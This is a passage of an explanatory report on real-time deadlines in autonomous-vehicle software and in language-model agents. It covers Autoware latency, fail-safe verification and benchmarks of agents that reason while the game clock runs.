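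He and Shi also found that one stage ran more slowly than its input arrived. Preparing each scan and finding the car's position from it took 122 milliseconds on average, while a new scan arrived about every 100 milliseconds. If the scans had formed a queue, the position estimate would have been about 1.8 seconds out of date after 10 seconds of driving. The system kept only the newest message, so it skipped scans and produced 7.5 positions a second. He and Shi replaced the message system for this stage with a shared area of memory in which new data overwrites old, and the rate rose to 9.5 positions a second. They estimate that the same change throughout Autoware would reduce the mean latency to 290 milliseconds, but they did not make it in the other stages.

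### Why rare misses remain

Guaranteeing a deadline conventionally requires knowing the worst-case execution time of every callback, but neural networks and modern processors make a useful bound on that time very hard to find. Liu, Wang and Shi (2022), in *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving*, timed eleven programs of the kinds that driving systems use. LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings, took 82 milliseconds on average and about 340 at worst. Over 95 per cent of its runs took less than 160 milliseconds, so a scheduler that reserved 340 would leave at least 180 unused in those runs. An A* route planner also varied, averaging 79 milliseconds, and its slowest run took 97 milliseconds longer than its fastest.

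Some of the variation comes from the scene. One of the object detectors proposes places where an object might be and then examines each one, so it takes longer on a busy street than on an empty road. Some comes from programs that compete for the same processors and memory. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes tests of Autoware on real hardware with simulated surroundings. Variable processor speeds increased the end-to-end latency, as did handling arriving messages before timers.

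Yano and Azumi conclude that a single worst-case bound is too pessimistic to use, while the longest measured time plus a safety margin may still be too short. They consider absolute timing guarantees impractical for driving software, so they accept that it will occasionally miss a deadline. Even a tiny probability of a miss matters because the software runs so often. If one scan in a million produces a late answer, a car that processes ten scans a second will have one about every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 such cars, each driving two hours a day, will have about 72 late answers a day.

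### Timing analyses and real systems

The simplest way to analyse a system of many callbacks is to draw it as a task graph, with an arrow from each task to those that need its result. If two chains run in parallel and meet at planning, planning must wait for the slower one. If every task has a time limit and there are enough processors, an engineer can add up the limits along the longest path and compare the total with the deadline. This works well when each task starts as soon as its inputs arrive, but it omits the time tasks spend waiting for timers.

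Cause-effect chain analysis includes the waiting, because it follows the data from one run of a task to the next. *Schedulable Job-Level Dependencies for Cause-Effect Chains via Graph Neural Networks* (2026) calculates the age of data along one path as

age = (R_max + C) − R_min,

where R_max is the latest time at which the last task may start reading, C is that task's execution time, and R_min is the earliest time at which the first task may start reading. In the example above, the last control run to use the scan starts at 640 milliseconds and takes 5, and perception reads the scan at 95. The formula gives 550 milliseconds. The scan had already waited 95 before perception read it, which brings the total back to 645.

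The bounds based on this formula assume that each task either holds back its output until a set time or always takes the same time to run, but ROS 2 enforces neither. Yano and Azumi point out that a callback can publish a message at any point while it runs, so even the weaker assumption that results appear only when a task finishes depends on programmers following it. Yano and Azumi favour a programming interface that ties each message to the end of its task.

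Probabilistic analysis replaces the single bound with a curve that gives the chance of exceeding each running time. An engineer can then choose a deadline to match the car's permitted failure rate. But late answers cluster. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is late overall, but all the late ones occur at crowded junctions, which make up 1 per cent of the driving. One answer in ten is then late at those junctions, where a quick reaction matters most. Yano and Azumi therefore suggest calculating the part of the running time that depends on the scene and treating only the rest as random.

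A fourth method checks progress while the chain runs. If perception has not finished by a cutoff time, the system can predict that the final command will be late and respond before the deadline passes. This makes the other analyses less critical, but someone still has to choose the cutoff time.

Each method deals with part of the problem, and Yano and Azumi know of no existing combination that can fully guarantee the safety of a complete driving system. The safety limit applies to a chain, for example, but the operating system schedules callbacks or the threads that run them. Most analyses model the main processor and leave out graphics processors and memory traffic, although perception depends on both. ROS 2 adds its own scheduler on top of the operating system's, and its message software runs further threads that the timing model does not include. Developers could remove some of this complexity,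 because it serves no purpose for driving.

### Driving with injected delay

A late command does not always cause an accident. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network* (May 2026), Weng and Yun used CARLA, a driving simulator, to measure how much delay one kind of driving software can tolerate. The software is a neural network that turns a single camera image and the car's speed directly into driving commands. They tested two versions of the network, one of which could switch between image sizes, and ran each with full-size and three-quarter-size images. Each of the four combinations drove 12 times at each delay, covering two routes in each of two towns at three levels of traffic. The simulator created the delay by keeping the previous command in force before applying the new one.

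With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the car completed 92 to 100 per cent of its routes, depending on the combination, and collided in 0 to 25 per cent of runs. At 200 milliseconds, it completed 0 to 8 per cent and collided in 83 to 100 per cent. Weng and Yun place the sharp drop in performance at about 150 milliseconds. Collisions rose sharply at that delay, but completion did not collapse for every combination. In one case with full-size images, the car still finished 11 of 12 routes but collided in 7.

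Longer stopping distances are unlikely to explain such a steep fall. A car at speed v with maximum braking a and delay L needs

d = v²/(2a) + vL

to stop. At 50 km/h, a delay of 200 milliseconds adds only 2.8 metres. Steering is a more likely cause. When the delay for full-size images rose from 100 to 150 milliseconds, the average number of lane crossings per route rose from about 10 to 67, although it varied widely between runs. A car that steers by an old image keeps turning after it has already turned far enough, and then corrects too late in the other direction.

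The experiment also changed the command rate along with the delay. For delays of 100 milliseconds or more, Weng and Yun made the interval between commands as long as the delay. At 200 milliseconds, the car received 5 new commands a second, compared with 20 without delay. Either change could have made the car unstable, and their effects cannot be separated in the results.

Autoware's mean latency of 522 milliseconds is far above the simulated network's 150-millisecond limit, yet the vehicle that He and Shi tested could drive. Autoware's control stage follows an already planned path and corrects the steering using position estimates that arrive much faster than new plans. Autoware also predicts where other road users will be. The simulated network handled everything in a single loop, so its limit does not apply to driving software in general.

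Weng and Yun reduced the harm by using small images on open road and full-size ones near traffic lights, where the network needs the detail. The delay was 100 milliseconds with small images and 150 with full-size ones, and the car completed all 12 routes without a collision. It still ran 17 red lights, compared with 43 when it used small images throughout. The car used exact data from the simulator to detect when a light was near, and a real car would need an accurate map for that.

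### The minimal-risk manoeuvre

When the normal chain fails or is about to miss a deadline, Autoware's last protection is the minimal-risk manoeuvre, an emergency stop. It has three steps:

1. A monitor detects that the chain is late or soon will be.
2. The system changes mode and gives control to backup copies of the position estimator, the planner and the control program. Some copies run on the same computer and others on a second one.
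3. The backup brings the car to a halt by dead reckoning, which means estimating its position from its own movement since the last reliable fix.

Dead reckoning is accurate enough only over short distances. If the estimated heading is wrong by one degree, the car drifts about half a metre sideways over 30 metres, which is roughly the distance it needs to stop from 50 km/h with moderate braking.

The backup must be able to run when the computer is overloaded, since an overload may be the reason for the stop. Yano and Azumi therefore give it the highest priority, above normal driving functions and far above logging or displays. Using a separate computer for each priority level would achieve this but require more space, power and money. If the functions share a computer, engineers must show that the less important ones cannot delay the backup, which remains an open problem on ordinary Linux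 with ROS 2.

Switching modes also takes time. Suppose a command must be ready within 500 milliseconds and the switch takes 200. If the monitor waits for the deadline to pass, a car moving at 40 mph begins its emergency stop after 700 milliseconds, having travelled 12.5 metres. If the monitor acts at 300 milliseconds, the stop begins after 500 milliseconds and 8.9 metres. But if one chain in 100 is still unfinished at 300 milliseconds, and most of those would have finished in time, a car that processes ten scans a second will make an unnecessary emergency stop about every 10 seconds. Yano and Azumi list when to switch as an unsolved problem, along with how to guarantee that the stop will meet its own deadlines after the switch.

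### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex design makes the switch depend on the car's situation as well as on whether its software is working properly. A complex controller normally drives, and a simple controller, which engineers can verify, is the backup. In every cycle, a third component checks whether the simple controller could still keep the car safe if the complex one drove for one more cycle. If not, it switches to the simple controller immediately. The design applies Littlewood and Rushby's two-channel idea to a moving vehicle.

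Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 13.9 metres a second (50 km/h), and the simple controller can only brake. It needs 0.3 seconds to react and then slows by 4 metres per second squared, so it stops within

13.9 × 0.3 + 13.9²/(2 × 4) = 28.3 metres.

The decision component checks every 0.1 seconds whether the complex controller can keep driving. The car travels 1.4 metres between checks, and the simple controller needs 28.3 metres to stop it. When the obstacle is 30 metres away, the complex controller may continue, because 28.6 metres will remain at the next check. At that check, another cycle would leave only 27.2 metres, so the simple controller takes over and stops the car 0.3 metres from the obstacle.

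The complex controller may contain bugs, intrinsic faults or a neural network that nobody can analyse, and it may fail to answer. The safety argument still holds as long as the simple controller and the decision component are correct and run on time. Developers can also update the complex controller without verifying it again. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proposes a similar module, called the Supervisor, for driving software that changes often and includes AI.

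The calculation is easy for one stationary obstacle. In traffic, the decision component has to allow for everything other road users might do in the next few seconds, so a simple braking rule may not be enough.

### Verifying each trajectory before driving it

Online verification performs this check for every planned movement while the car drives. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, demonstrated an early version with test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. The best-known study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in September 2020, by Pek and colleagues. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, set out how such a method works:

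1. Any planner proposes a trajectory, a path with a speed at each point. It may assume that other road users will do what is most likely.
2. The verifier computes every place that each of them could reach by moving legally and within physical limits.
3. It finds the last point on the trajectory from which the car could still avoid all those places by braking or swerving.
4. From that point it plans a fail-safe trajectory, which must end in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.
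5. If it succeeds in time, the car may follow the new trajectory up to that point, with the fail-safe trajectory attached. Otherwise the car continues with the trajectory it verified earlier, including the fail-safe part.

The safety argument is a proof by induction. The car begins at a standstill, which is safe. If it has a verified trajectory in one cycle, then in the next it either receives a new one or keeps the old one, and both end safely. The car therefore still has a safe trajectory if the planner misses its deadline. It can abandon a fail-safe manoeuvre and return to normal driving as soon as the verifier approves a new trajectory.

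A car behind another vehicle can be in a safe state without stopping, if it keeps enough distance to brake when the other does. Under the assumptions that Pek and Althoff use, the required distance is

v²/(2a) − w²/(2b) + vδ,

where v and a are the car's speed and braking, w and b are those of the vehicle ahead, and δ (delta) is the car's reaction time. If both travel at 13.9 metres a second, the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the other vehicle brakes at 5 and the reaction time is 0.3 seconds, the distance is 9 metres.

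The verifier needs computing time too, and more of it in dense traffic. *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, by Gruber and Althoff, describes an anytime algorithm that first gives a quick answer from a rough model that overestimates what other road users can do, then refines it if time remains. An early answer may reject a safe trajectory, but it does not approve an unsafe one.

### Tests in simulation, on a track and in recorded traffic

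The 2020 study tested the method in simulation, using data recorded in real traffic. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, Benjamin Heydecker of University College London says the study combined the verifier with three driving programs in two traffic scenes. He accepts that the examples illustrate safe operation under the stated conditions.

Pek and Althoff also tested their version in 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series. In one, they gave the car a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and made it weave from side to side. The car accelerated towards a foam dummy vehicle until the verifier's fail-safe trajectory stopped it just in front of the dummy. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, it swerved round a foam pedestrian whose movement into the road was simulated.

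The car remained safe in all 127 experiments. Even if the experiments were independent and typical of dangerous situations, the 3/n rule would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 42. Pek and Althoff chose simple situations, so the experiments mainly show that a real car can follow the fail-safe trajectories.

To see how often the verifier would intervene in ordinary traffic, they recorded four drives by a human between two BMW sites in the Munich area and ran the verifier on the data afterwards. In the drive with the most interventions, it approved 6,056 of 6,157 situations. Pek and Althoff examined the other 101 by hand:

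| Reason for the intervention | Situations | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
| The sensors left too much uncertainty | 18 | Justified |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Justified |
| The model lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | False alarm |
| The program failed to find a trajectory | 14 | False alarm |
| A vehicle drove off the map into a parking area | 7 | False alarm |

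The longest false alarm would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30 per cent. Of the 101 interventions, 47 came from 18 uncertain situations, some of which may have been harmless. If all 47 count as false alarms, 72 interventions were unnecessary. The verifier never controlled the car on these drives, so nobody knows how other drivers would have reacted.

In these tests, prediction took 20.1 milliseconds on average and fail-safe planning took 16.1 milliseconds. Pek and Althoff describe the method as fast enough for real time, with computation times under 40 milliseconds, but an average is not a worst-case bound. The lack of a bound is less serious in this design than it would be elsewhere, because the car keeps to its previous safe trajectory when verification is late. Slow verification would make the car brake more often, but the car would still be protected.

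### Whether stopping is safe

Harold Thimbleby of Swansea University objects that the 2020 study treats stationary cars as safe, when in many cases they are not, such as on British motorways. A car that stops in a live lane may avoid hitting anything and still cause a crash behind it. In most of the earlier incidents with Uber's test cars, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind.

Pek and Althoff partly address this problem by including following another vehicle at a safe distance in their definition of a safe state. They also give standstill in dedicated areas as an example of where a manoeuvre should end. However, their verifier ignores vehicles behind the car in the same lane, because the law requires them to keep their distance. This assigns responsibility for a rear-end collision but does not prevent one. The problem is harder for the minimal-risk manoeuvre, since a car that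 has lost its normal perception may be unable to look for a better place to stop.

The verifier allows 0.3 seconds for the brakes or steering to respond, and the fail-safe trajectory is ready in advance, so the car does not have to plan during the emergency. But Pek and Althoff also assume that the sensors detect an obstacle as soon as it comes into view. If the data is half a second old, as it would be on average at the end of Autoware's chain, a car at 13.9 metres a second has moved about 7 metres since the scan. An engineer can correct for this by predicting other road users' positions from the time of the scan instead of the time of the check, but the possible positions then cover a larger area and the car has to drive more cautiously. The correction also needs a reliable limit on the age of the data, so safety again depends on the software's timing, which the verifier was supposed to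 prevent.

### What other road users may do

The guarantee applies only when other road users behave legally. Ron Chrisley of the University of Sussex says it will be "cold comfort" to victims' families that the automated car did not strictly cause a collision it could have avoided. John McDermid of the University of York expects the public would not accept such a defence.

Pek and Althoff answer that their prediction can adapt to an individual who breaks the rules, and that regulators could widen the range of behaviour the verifier must consider. The settings still need limits, and in their tests the prediction allowed pedestrians to move at up to 2 metres a second. Someone moving at that speed takes 2 seconds to reach the car's path from 4 metres away, but a person running twice as fast takes only one. A higher limit would protect the runner but also make the car slow down for many people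 who are only walking along the pavement.

Heydecker considers the method so cautious that it would lead to slow, stop-and-go driving. He suggests using it in squares where cars move slowly among pedestrians, or on roads reserved for automated vehicles. McDermid notes that in one of the 2020 study's examples the car would have followed fail-safe trajectories more than half the time, which could itself be dangerous. The figure was only 1.6 per cent in the Munich recordings, but these show a human driving mostly on roads with right of way. The rate evidently depends on the place and the driver, and neither figure predicts how often an automated car would follow fail-safe trajectories across a whole city.

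McDermid's other, more fundamental objection is that the planner and the verifier will probably share sensors to save money, so both can rely on the same mistake. He gives the misclassification in the Tempe crash as an example. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, the verifier will approve a trajectory straight through her. Pek and Althoff allow for measurement errors by enlarging the area an object may occupy, but this works only for objects the sensors have found. A second set of sensors of a different type would help, unless both sets missed the same object.

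## Language-model agents in games that do not wait

A language model can also serve as a planner. It reads a description of the situation, writes out its reasoning and ends with an action, which a surrounding program carries out. Researchers call the model and program together an agent. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and may produce thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, so longer reasoning delays the action.

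Most tests of these agents don't show the effects of that delay, because the test environment changes only when the agent acts. An agent can take ten minutes over a move and the board will stay the same, so it can't miss a deadline or act on stale state. Researchers on conventional planners also long assumed that the world doesn't change during planning.

*Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tested models on the same 100 small visual games at different speeds. At its highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 9 per cent of the games at normal speed, 48 per cent at one-sixteenth speed and 75 per cent when the game paused for each action. At the low setting, it solved 8 per cent at normal speed and 58 per cent when the game paused. The extra reasoning therefore raised the share of games solved by 17 percentage points with pauses, but by only one point at normal speed.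 The games were hard for people too, as one of the researchers solved 9 of 20 at normal speed.

### Three games on a token clock

Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built a test called Real-Time Reasoning Gym, in which the game moves on whether or not the agent has answered. It has three games, each lasting up to 100 steps:

- In Freeway, the player crosses eight lanes of traffic. A car that hits the player sends it back to the start.
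- In Snake, a snake eats apples that disappear after a fixed number of steps. It grows with each apple and dies if it hits a wall, an obstacle or its own body.
- In Overcooked, the agent and a partner, which follows a script, cook and serve onion soup in a shared kitchen.

The game advances one step each time the agent has generated a fixed number of tokens, from 32,000 at the slowest setting to 4,000 at the fastest. If the agent has no valid action ready, the game applies a default. The player in Freeway and the snake continue in the same direction, and the cook stands still. This fallback is not always safe, since a snake that keeps going straight eventually hits a wall.

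Wen and colleagues could also make each game harder, for example by adding obstacles to Snake. Every agent played 32 times at each setting, four times on each of eight versions of the game. The researchers scaled the results from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best result from any run of that game.

### Quick answers and long plans

The main experiments used two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The reactive agent ran DeepSeek-V3, which writes little reasoning and can answer within every step. The planning agent ran DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, often across several steps of the game, and then gives a series of moves. A third agent, AgileThinker, ran both models at once. Their average scores over the three games at medium difficulty were:

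| Tokens per step | Planning agent | Reactive agent | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

The planning agent's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05, with most of the drop between 16,000 and 8,000 tokens. At the fastest setting, it averaged fewer than one apple per three games of Snake. The reactive agent's score did not change, because it finished its answer in time at every speed.

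Greater difficulty, by contrast, hurt the reactive agent more than AgileThinker. With 8,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent's score fell from 0.89 on the easy versions to 0.15 on the hard ones because it did not look far enough ahead, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

R1 averaged only 0.01 when its reasoning was cut off at the deadline, compared with 0.39 for V3. Unlike an anytime algorithm, R1 often had no usable move when it was cut off, so the game mostly fell back on the default.

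Wen and colleagues also had R1 write a short program that chose each move from the current state. This worked well in Freeway, where a simple search finds a route, and scored 0.94 at the slowest setting. It did much worse in Snake, where one program looked only five moves ahead. Writing code also helped in Aggarwal and Welleck's live games, where GPT-6 Astra solved 31 per cent when it could write code during play and 9 per cent when it could not. As with CIRCA's scheduled reactions, the slow reasoning happens before the agent has to act, but nobody proves that the code keeps the player safe.

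### A plan for a snake that has moved

A sound plan can fail if the game state changes while the agent is still planning. In one game that Wen and colleagues describe, eating the nearest apple would trap the growing snake. The reactive agent headed for the apple and collided three steps later. The planning agent recognised the trap and saw that the apple would last long enough to eat later. But at step 3 it was still reasoning about the board from step 1, while the default action moved the snake left. The agent then followed its obsolete plan and hit a wall.

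Suppose a snake is moving left and has two free squares before the wall. The planner decides to move left once more and then turn up. If the reasoning takes two steps of the game, the snake keeps moving left by default and uses both free squares, so the first move of the plan kills it. A plan validator would have accepted this plan, because it is valid from the state the planner received.

Atkins and Durfee avoided this problem in their aircraft experiments by having the planner cover every state the aircraft could reach during planning. To do the same, a language model would need a good estimate of how long its own reasoning will take. When Wen and colleagues gave another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, explicit limits on its reasoning, it often exceeded them.

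Faster games make the problem worse. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a shooting game with up to four players. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro hit its target with 82 per cent of its shots when the game waited for each answer, but with 23 per cent when the game advanced every 40 milliseconds. Its median answer took 3.2 seconds, or about 80 steps of the game, so the target had often moved away. A simple bot with fixed rules hit with 32 per cent of its shots in both cases.

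An agent's information can also become outdated in office-style work, when it hands parts of a task to other agents and keeps working in the meantime. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) compared delivering those agents' results one by one, as the task changed, with delivering them in batches. All nine agents tested did worse when results arrived one by one, though the average difference was modest (26.0 per cent success, compared with 29.7 per cent for batches).

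### Two threads at once

AgileThinker is designed to keep the benefits of long reasoning without waiting for it to finish. R1 reasons continuously in a planning thread. Near the end of each step, V3 starts in a reactive thread, reads the current state and R1's reasoning so far, and chooses one move. In the Snake game with the trap, V3 found the warning about the nearest apple in R1's unfinished reasoning, checked it against the current board, and moved up towards a safer apple.

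The reactive thread needs enough time to use this advice. When a step lasted 8,000 tokens, the best share for V3 was about 5,000 of them in Freeway and 2,000 in the other games, and 500 was too few. A developer has to find the right share by experiment. When time is plentiful, the second thread adds nothing. In Snake at the slowest setting, the planning agent scored 0.96 and AgileThinker 0.83.

Two models running at once also use more computing power than one, which might explain the higher scores. Wen and colleagues checked this by making the threads take turns, so that together they generated tokens no faster than a single model. At medium difficulty and 8,000 tokens per step, this version scored 0.72 in Freeway, 0.58 in Snake and 0.85 in Overcooked, compared with 0.32, 0.49 and 0.37 for the reactive agent. Most of the gain therefore came from combining the two kinds of reasoning.

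AgileThinker resembles Simplex, but its fast component is also a language model, and nobody has verified it. AgileThinker also needs access to the planning model's reasoning as the model writes it, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not provide. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) describes a way for one model to reason and react at the same time. In two tests based on the shooting game Doom, the model reacted much faster this way than when it reasoned and reacted in sequence, and it kept the benefit of reasoning.

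### From tokens to minutes

Counting tokens makes the experiments repeatable. The same model can be fast one day and slow the next, depending on the hardware that runs it, but 8,000 tokens are always 8,000 tokens. To see whether the count also reflects real time, Wen and colleagues recorded runs on DeepSeek's own online service and fitted a straight line:

T = 0.0473 N + 334.55,

where T is the total running time in seconds and N is the number of tokens generated. The line accounted for 99.86 per cent of the variation. They then repeated the comparison with a real clock and six minutes per step, which is roughly the time the service needs for 8,000 tokens:

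| Game | Planning agent | Reactive agent | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Snake | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Overcooked | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.89 |

The agents ranked in the same order as in the simulated runs. The close fit is weaker evidence about deadlines, because it describes total times. A 100-step game at 8,000 tokens per step takes about ten and a half hours. If one answer came six minutes late, the agent would miss a whole step, but the total would change by only about 1 per cent.

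A token count also leaves out the time a model takes to read its input, network delays and time spent waiting on a busy server. Wen and colleagues point out that it is unsuitable for comparing different models because they divide text into tokens differently.

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, tested several models under three clocks. One stopped while the model reasoned, one charged a second for every 64 tokens, and one ran in real time. With high reasoning effort, the success rates on 50 web tasks and games were:

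| Model | Paused | Token clock | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% | 34% | 24% |

For both models, the token clock reproduced most of the loss. The share it reproduces depends on the chosen exchange rate, which was 64 tokens a second.

Wen and colleagues' games also run slowly. At the speed of DeepSeek's service, even the fastest setting allows about three minutes per step, whereas a car's lidar produces ten scans a second. The games still test whether an agent can meet a deadline, but a good score does not mean that the agent could control a vehicle.

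### Training under time pressure

AgileThinker changes the program around the models and leaves the models as they were. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, instead trained a model to decide for itself when to stop reasoning. They used Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, and two games: Snake and Frogger, which is similar to Freeway except that a collision ends the game. In each game the model practised three tasks by trial and error, receiving a reward for success, and Schneider and colleagues kept a fourth task for testing. They call their method real-time reasoning training. It combines three techniques:

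1. The model practises in a game that moves on while it reasons, so it experiences the consequences of being late.
2. The program inserts each new state of the game into the model's reasoning as soon as it occurs. Ordinarily an agent receives a new state only after it has acted, so it may finish a long chain of reasoning about a board that no longer exists.
3. Training starts slowly, with 1,600 tokens per step, and speeds up on a fixed schedule. To reach 50 tokens per step by the end, the schedule shortens the step by about a fifth after every 40 of the 640 rounds of training.

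To measure the contribution of each technique, Schneider and colleagues added them one at a time and tested the results in Snake. Each figure in this table is the average reward, out of 1, over 2,048 games per task:

| Training | Practised tasks, 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens | New task, 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
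| Game moves during reasoning | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| New states added | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gradual speed-up added | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Practice in a moving game produced most of the improvement. Seeing new states while reasoning helped mainly at 200 tokens per step, perhaps because a model with only 50 tokens has little reasoning left to correct. The gradual speed-up helped most on the practised tasks at high speed, but added only 0.03 on the new task at 50 tokens. Because the techniques were added in a fixed order, the table can't show how well the second or third would work without the earlier ones.

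Across both games, the agent trained without time pressure lost at least 97 per cent of its reward as the step shrank from 400 tokens to 50. The agent with all three techniques lost 18 per cent on practised tasks and 31 per cent on new ones.

Schneider and colleagues also sorted the failures. A real-time error is a failure by inaction, as when a car hits the frog while the model is still reasoning. A logic error is a bad move. These correspond roughly to the deadline violations and heuristic failures in Chen and colleagues' model. For the new Frogger task, a trip across the road and back, the outcomes at 50 tokens per step were:

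| Agent | Real-time errors | Logic errors | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without time pressure | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained with a cut-off at each step | 0.0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| Trained with all three techniques | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

The first agent made no bad moves because it never finished choosing a move. The cut-off prevented late answers by construction, but led to bad ones instead. Only the third agent kept both kinds of failure fairly low, by reasoning for longer when the situation allowed.

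AgileThinker did poorly in this study, averaging 18 per cent of the possible reward on new tasks. Schneider and colleagues built their version from the small model that had trained without time pressure, and gave it 50 to 400 tokens per step. In the earlier study, Wen and colleagues used much larger models with no special training and gave them 4,000 to 32,000. The two studies' scores are therefore not comparable, so the low average does not contradict the earlier results. Neither study tested a large model that had trained under time pressure.

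The gradual speed-up also requires control over how fast the environment changes. A trainer can slow down a simulator but not real traffic, so a robot would have to learn in simulation first.

### Time limits in everyday tasks

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office and household tasks in a simulated smartphone, where the clock runs while the model generates its answer. Games make every step urgent, whereas in *Gaia2* one group of tasks depends on timing. In one example, the agent messages the user's colleagues to ask who will order a cab, and must order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes.

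The models date from 2025. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had the best overall score, at 42 per cent, but failed every time-sensitive task in all three runs. The best score on those tasks was 8.5 per cent, by a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. GPT-5's results at three levels of effort show the conflict between reasoning and timing:

| Reasoning effort | Tasks that need many actions in the right order | Time-sensitive tasks |
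|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

Froger and colleagues then ran the time-sensitive tasks again without counting the time the models took to generate answers. The success rate of GPT-5 with high effort rose from 0 to 34.4 per cent, and that of Claude 4 Sonnet from 8.1 to 26.7 per cent. Delay therefore caused many of the failures, but both models still failed most of the tasks without it. Some of the remaining failures may be due to the program around the model, which could take only one action at a time, although some tasks required several within a short period.

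### Average scores and rare failures

These tests are large enough to rank designs, since the differences between agents are often huge. They are much less useful for estimating how often a given agent would fail in service, partly because an average score can completely hide failures, even ones that would be unacceptable in a delivery robot. In Freeway, a player that waits for gaps and crosses safely in 30 steps gets the same score, 0.79, as one that is hit by a car at step 15 and then crosses in another 15.

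In Realtime-Bench's real-time runs, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, attempted each of 50 tasks three times and succeeded in 44 per cent of its attempts. It completed 18 of the tasks (36 per cent) all three times, whereas about 9 per cent would be expected if every task were equally hard and every attempt independent. On the other 32 tasks, it succeeded in only 12 of 96 attempts. Its reliability in service would therefore depend mostly on which kind of task it was given, so a developer would need to know the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of task arises, before relying on the average.

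The number of runs also limits what a good score can establish. If an agent completed all 32 runs at one of Wen and colleagues' settings without a failure, the 3/n rule would support a failure rate below about 9 per cent, but only if the runs were independent. They are not fully independent, because the agent played each of the eight versions four times. Schneider and colleagues played far more games, but their best agent lost 5 per cent of the new Frogger games at the slowest speed they tested.

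Neither study sets a bound on the worst case. A language model's reasoning has no known maximum length unless a program limits the number of tokens, and that limit does not ensure a good answer. Converting the limit to seconds would also require a bound on the time per token, which neither study provides. A designer with a hard deadline can instead keep the machine safe while the planner works, as CIRCA does, but the default actions in these games do not provide that protection.

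## Language-model decisions with deadlines in simulated laboratories

In an automated laboratory, a language model may have to decide whether to keep a sample before the next step of the process is due. If its answer comes late, the control software can fall back on rejecting the sample, which is safe but may waste good material. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) studied such decisions in simulation in *Late but Valuable*. They cite a reaction that has to stop after 35 seconds as an example of how strict real laboratory deadlines can be.

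An answer that matches the fallback changes nothing, because the software would have rejected the sample anyway. Extra reasoning helps only if it finishes in time and leads to a better action than rejection.

### Scoring against the best possible decision

The simulated laboratory either draws optical fibre or makes quantum dots, which are semiconductor nanoparticles. Each process has a setting x between −1 and 1, and the quality of a sample depends on how far x is from an unknown best setting z:

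quality = 0.98 × e^(−r(x − z)²).

There are 21 possible values of z and two of r, which controls how sharply quality falls with distance. That makes 42 possible states, all equally likely at first. A sample is good if its quality is at least 0.8. With x at 0, 12 of the 42 states give a good sample, so the probability of a good one is 0.29 before anyone measures it.

The language model receives one, three or five noisy measurements of the quality and the distance. From the same measurements, an ordinary program can compute exactly how probable each state is, because it has a complete list of states and the noise follows a known distribution. Adding up the probabilities of the states with a good sample gives p. Accepting a good sample scores 1, accepting a bad one scores −1 and rejecting scores 0, apart from a tiny charge that applies to both actions. Accepting is therefore worth

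p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

on average, and the best decision is to accept whenever p is above 0.5.

People who test planners rarely have such an answer key. It let Barazandeh and colleagues score most decisions by their expected value, so those scores don't depend on how a particular sample turns out. If p is 0.9, accepting scores 0.8 even when the sample is bad. The loss from a decision is the value of the best action minus the value of the chosen one.

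### Reasoning with and without a deadline

The main studies used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 in two modes. In fast mode it answers directly, and in thinking mode it may reason first for any length of time.

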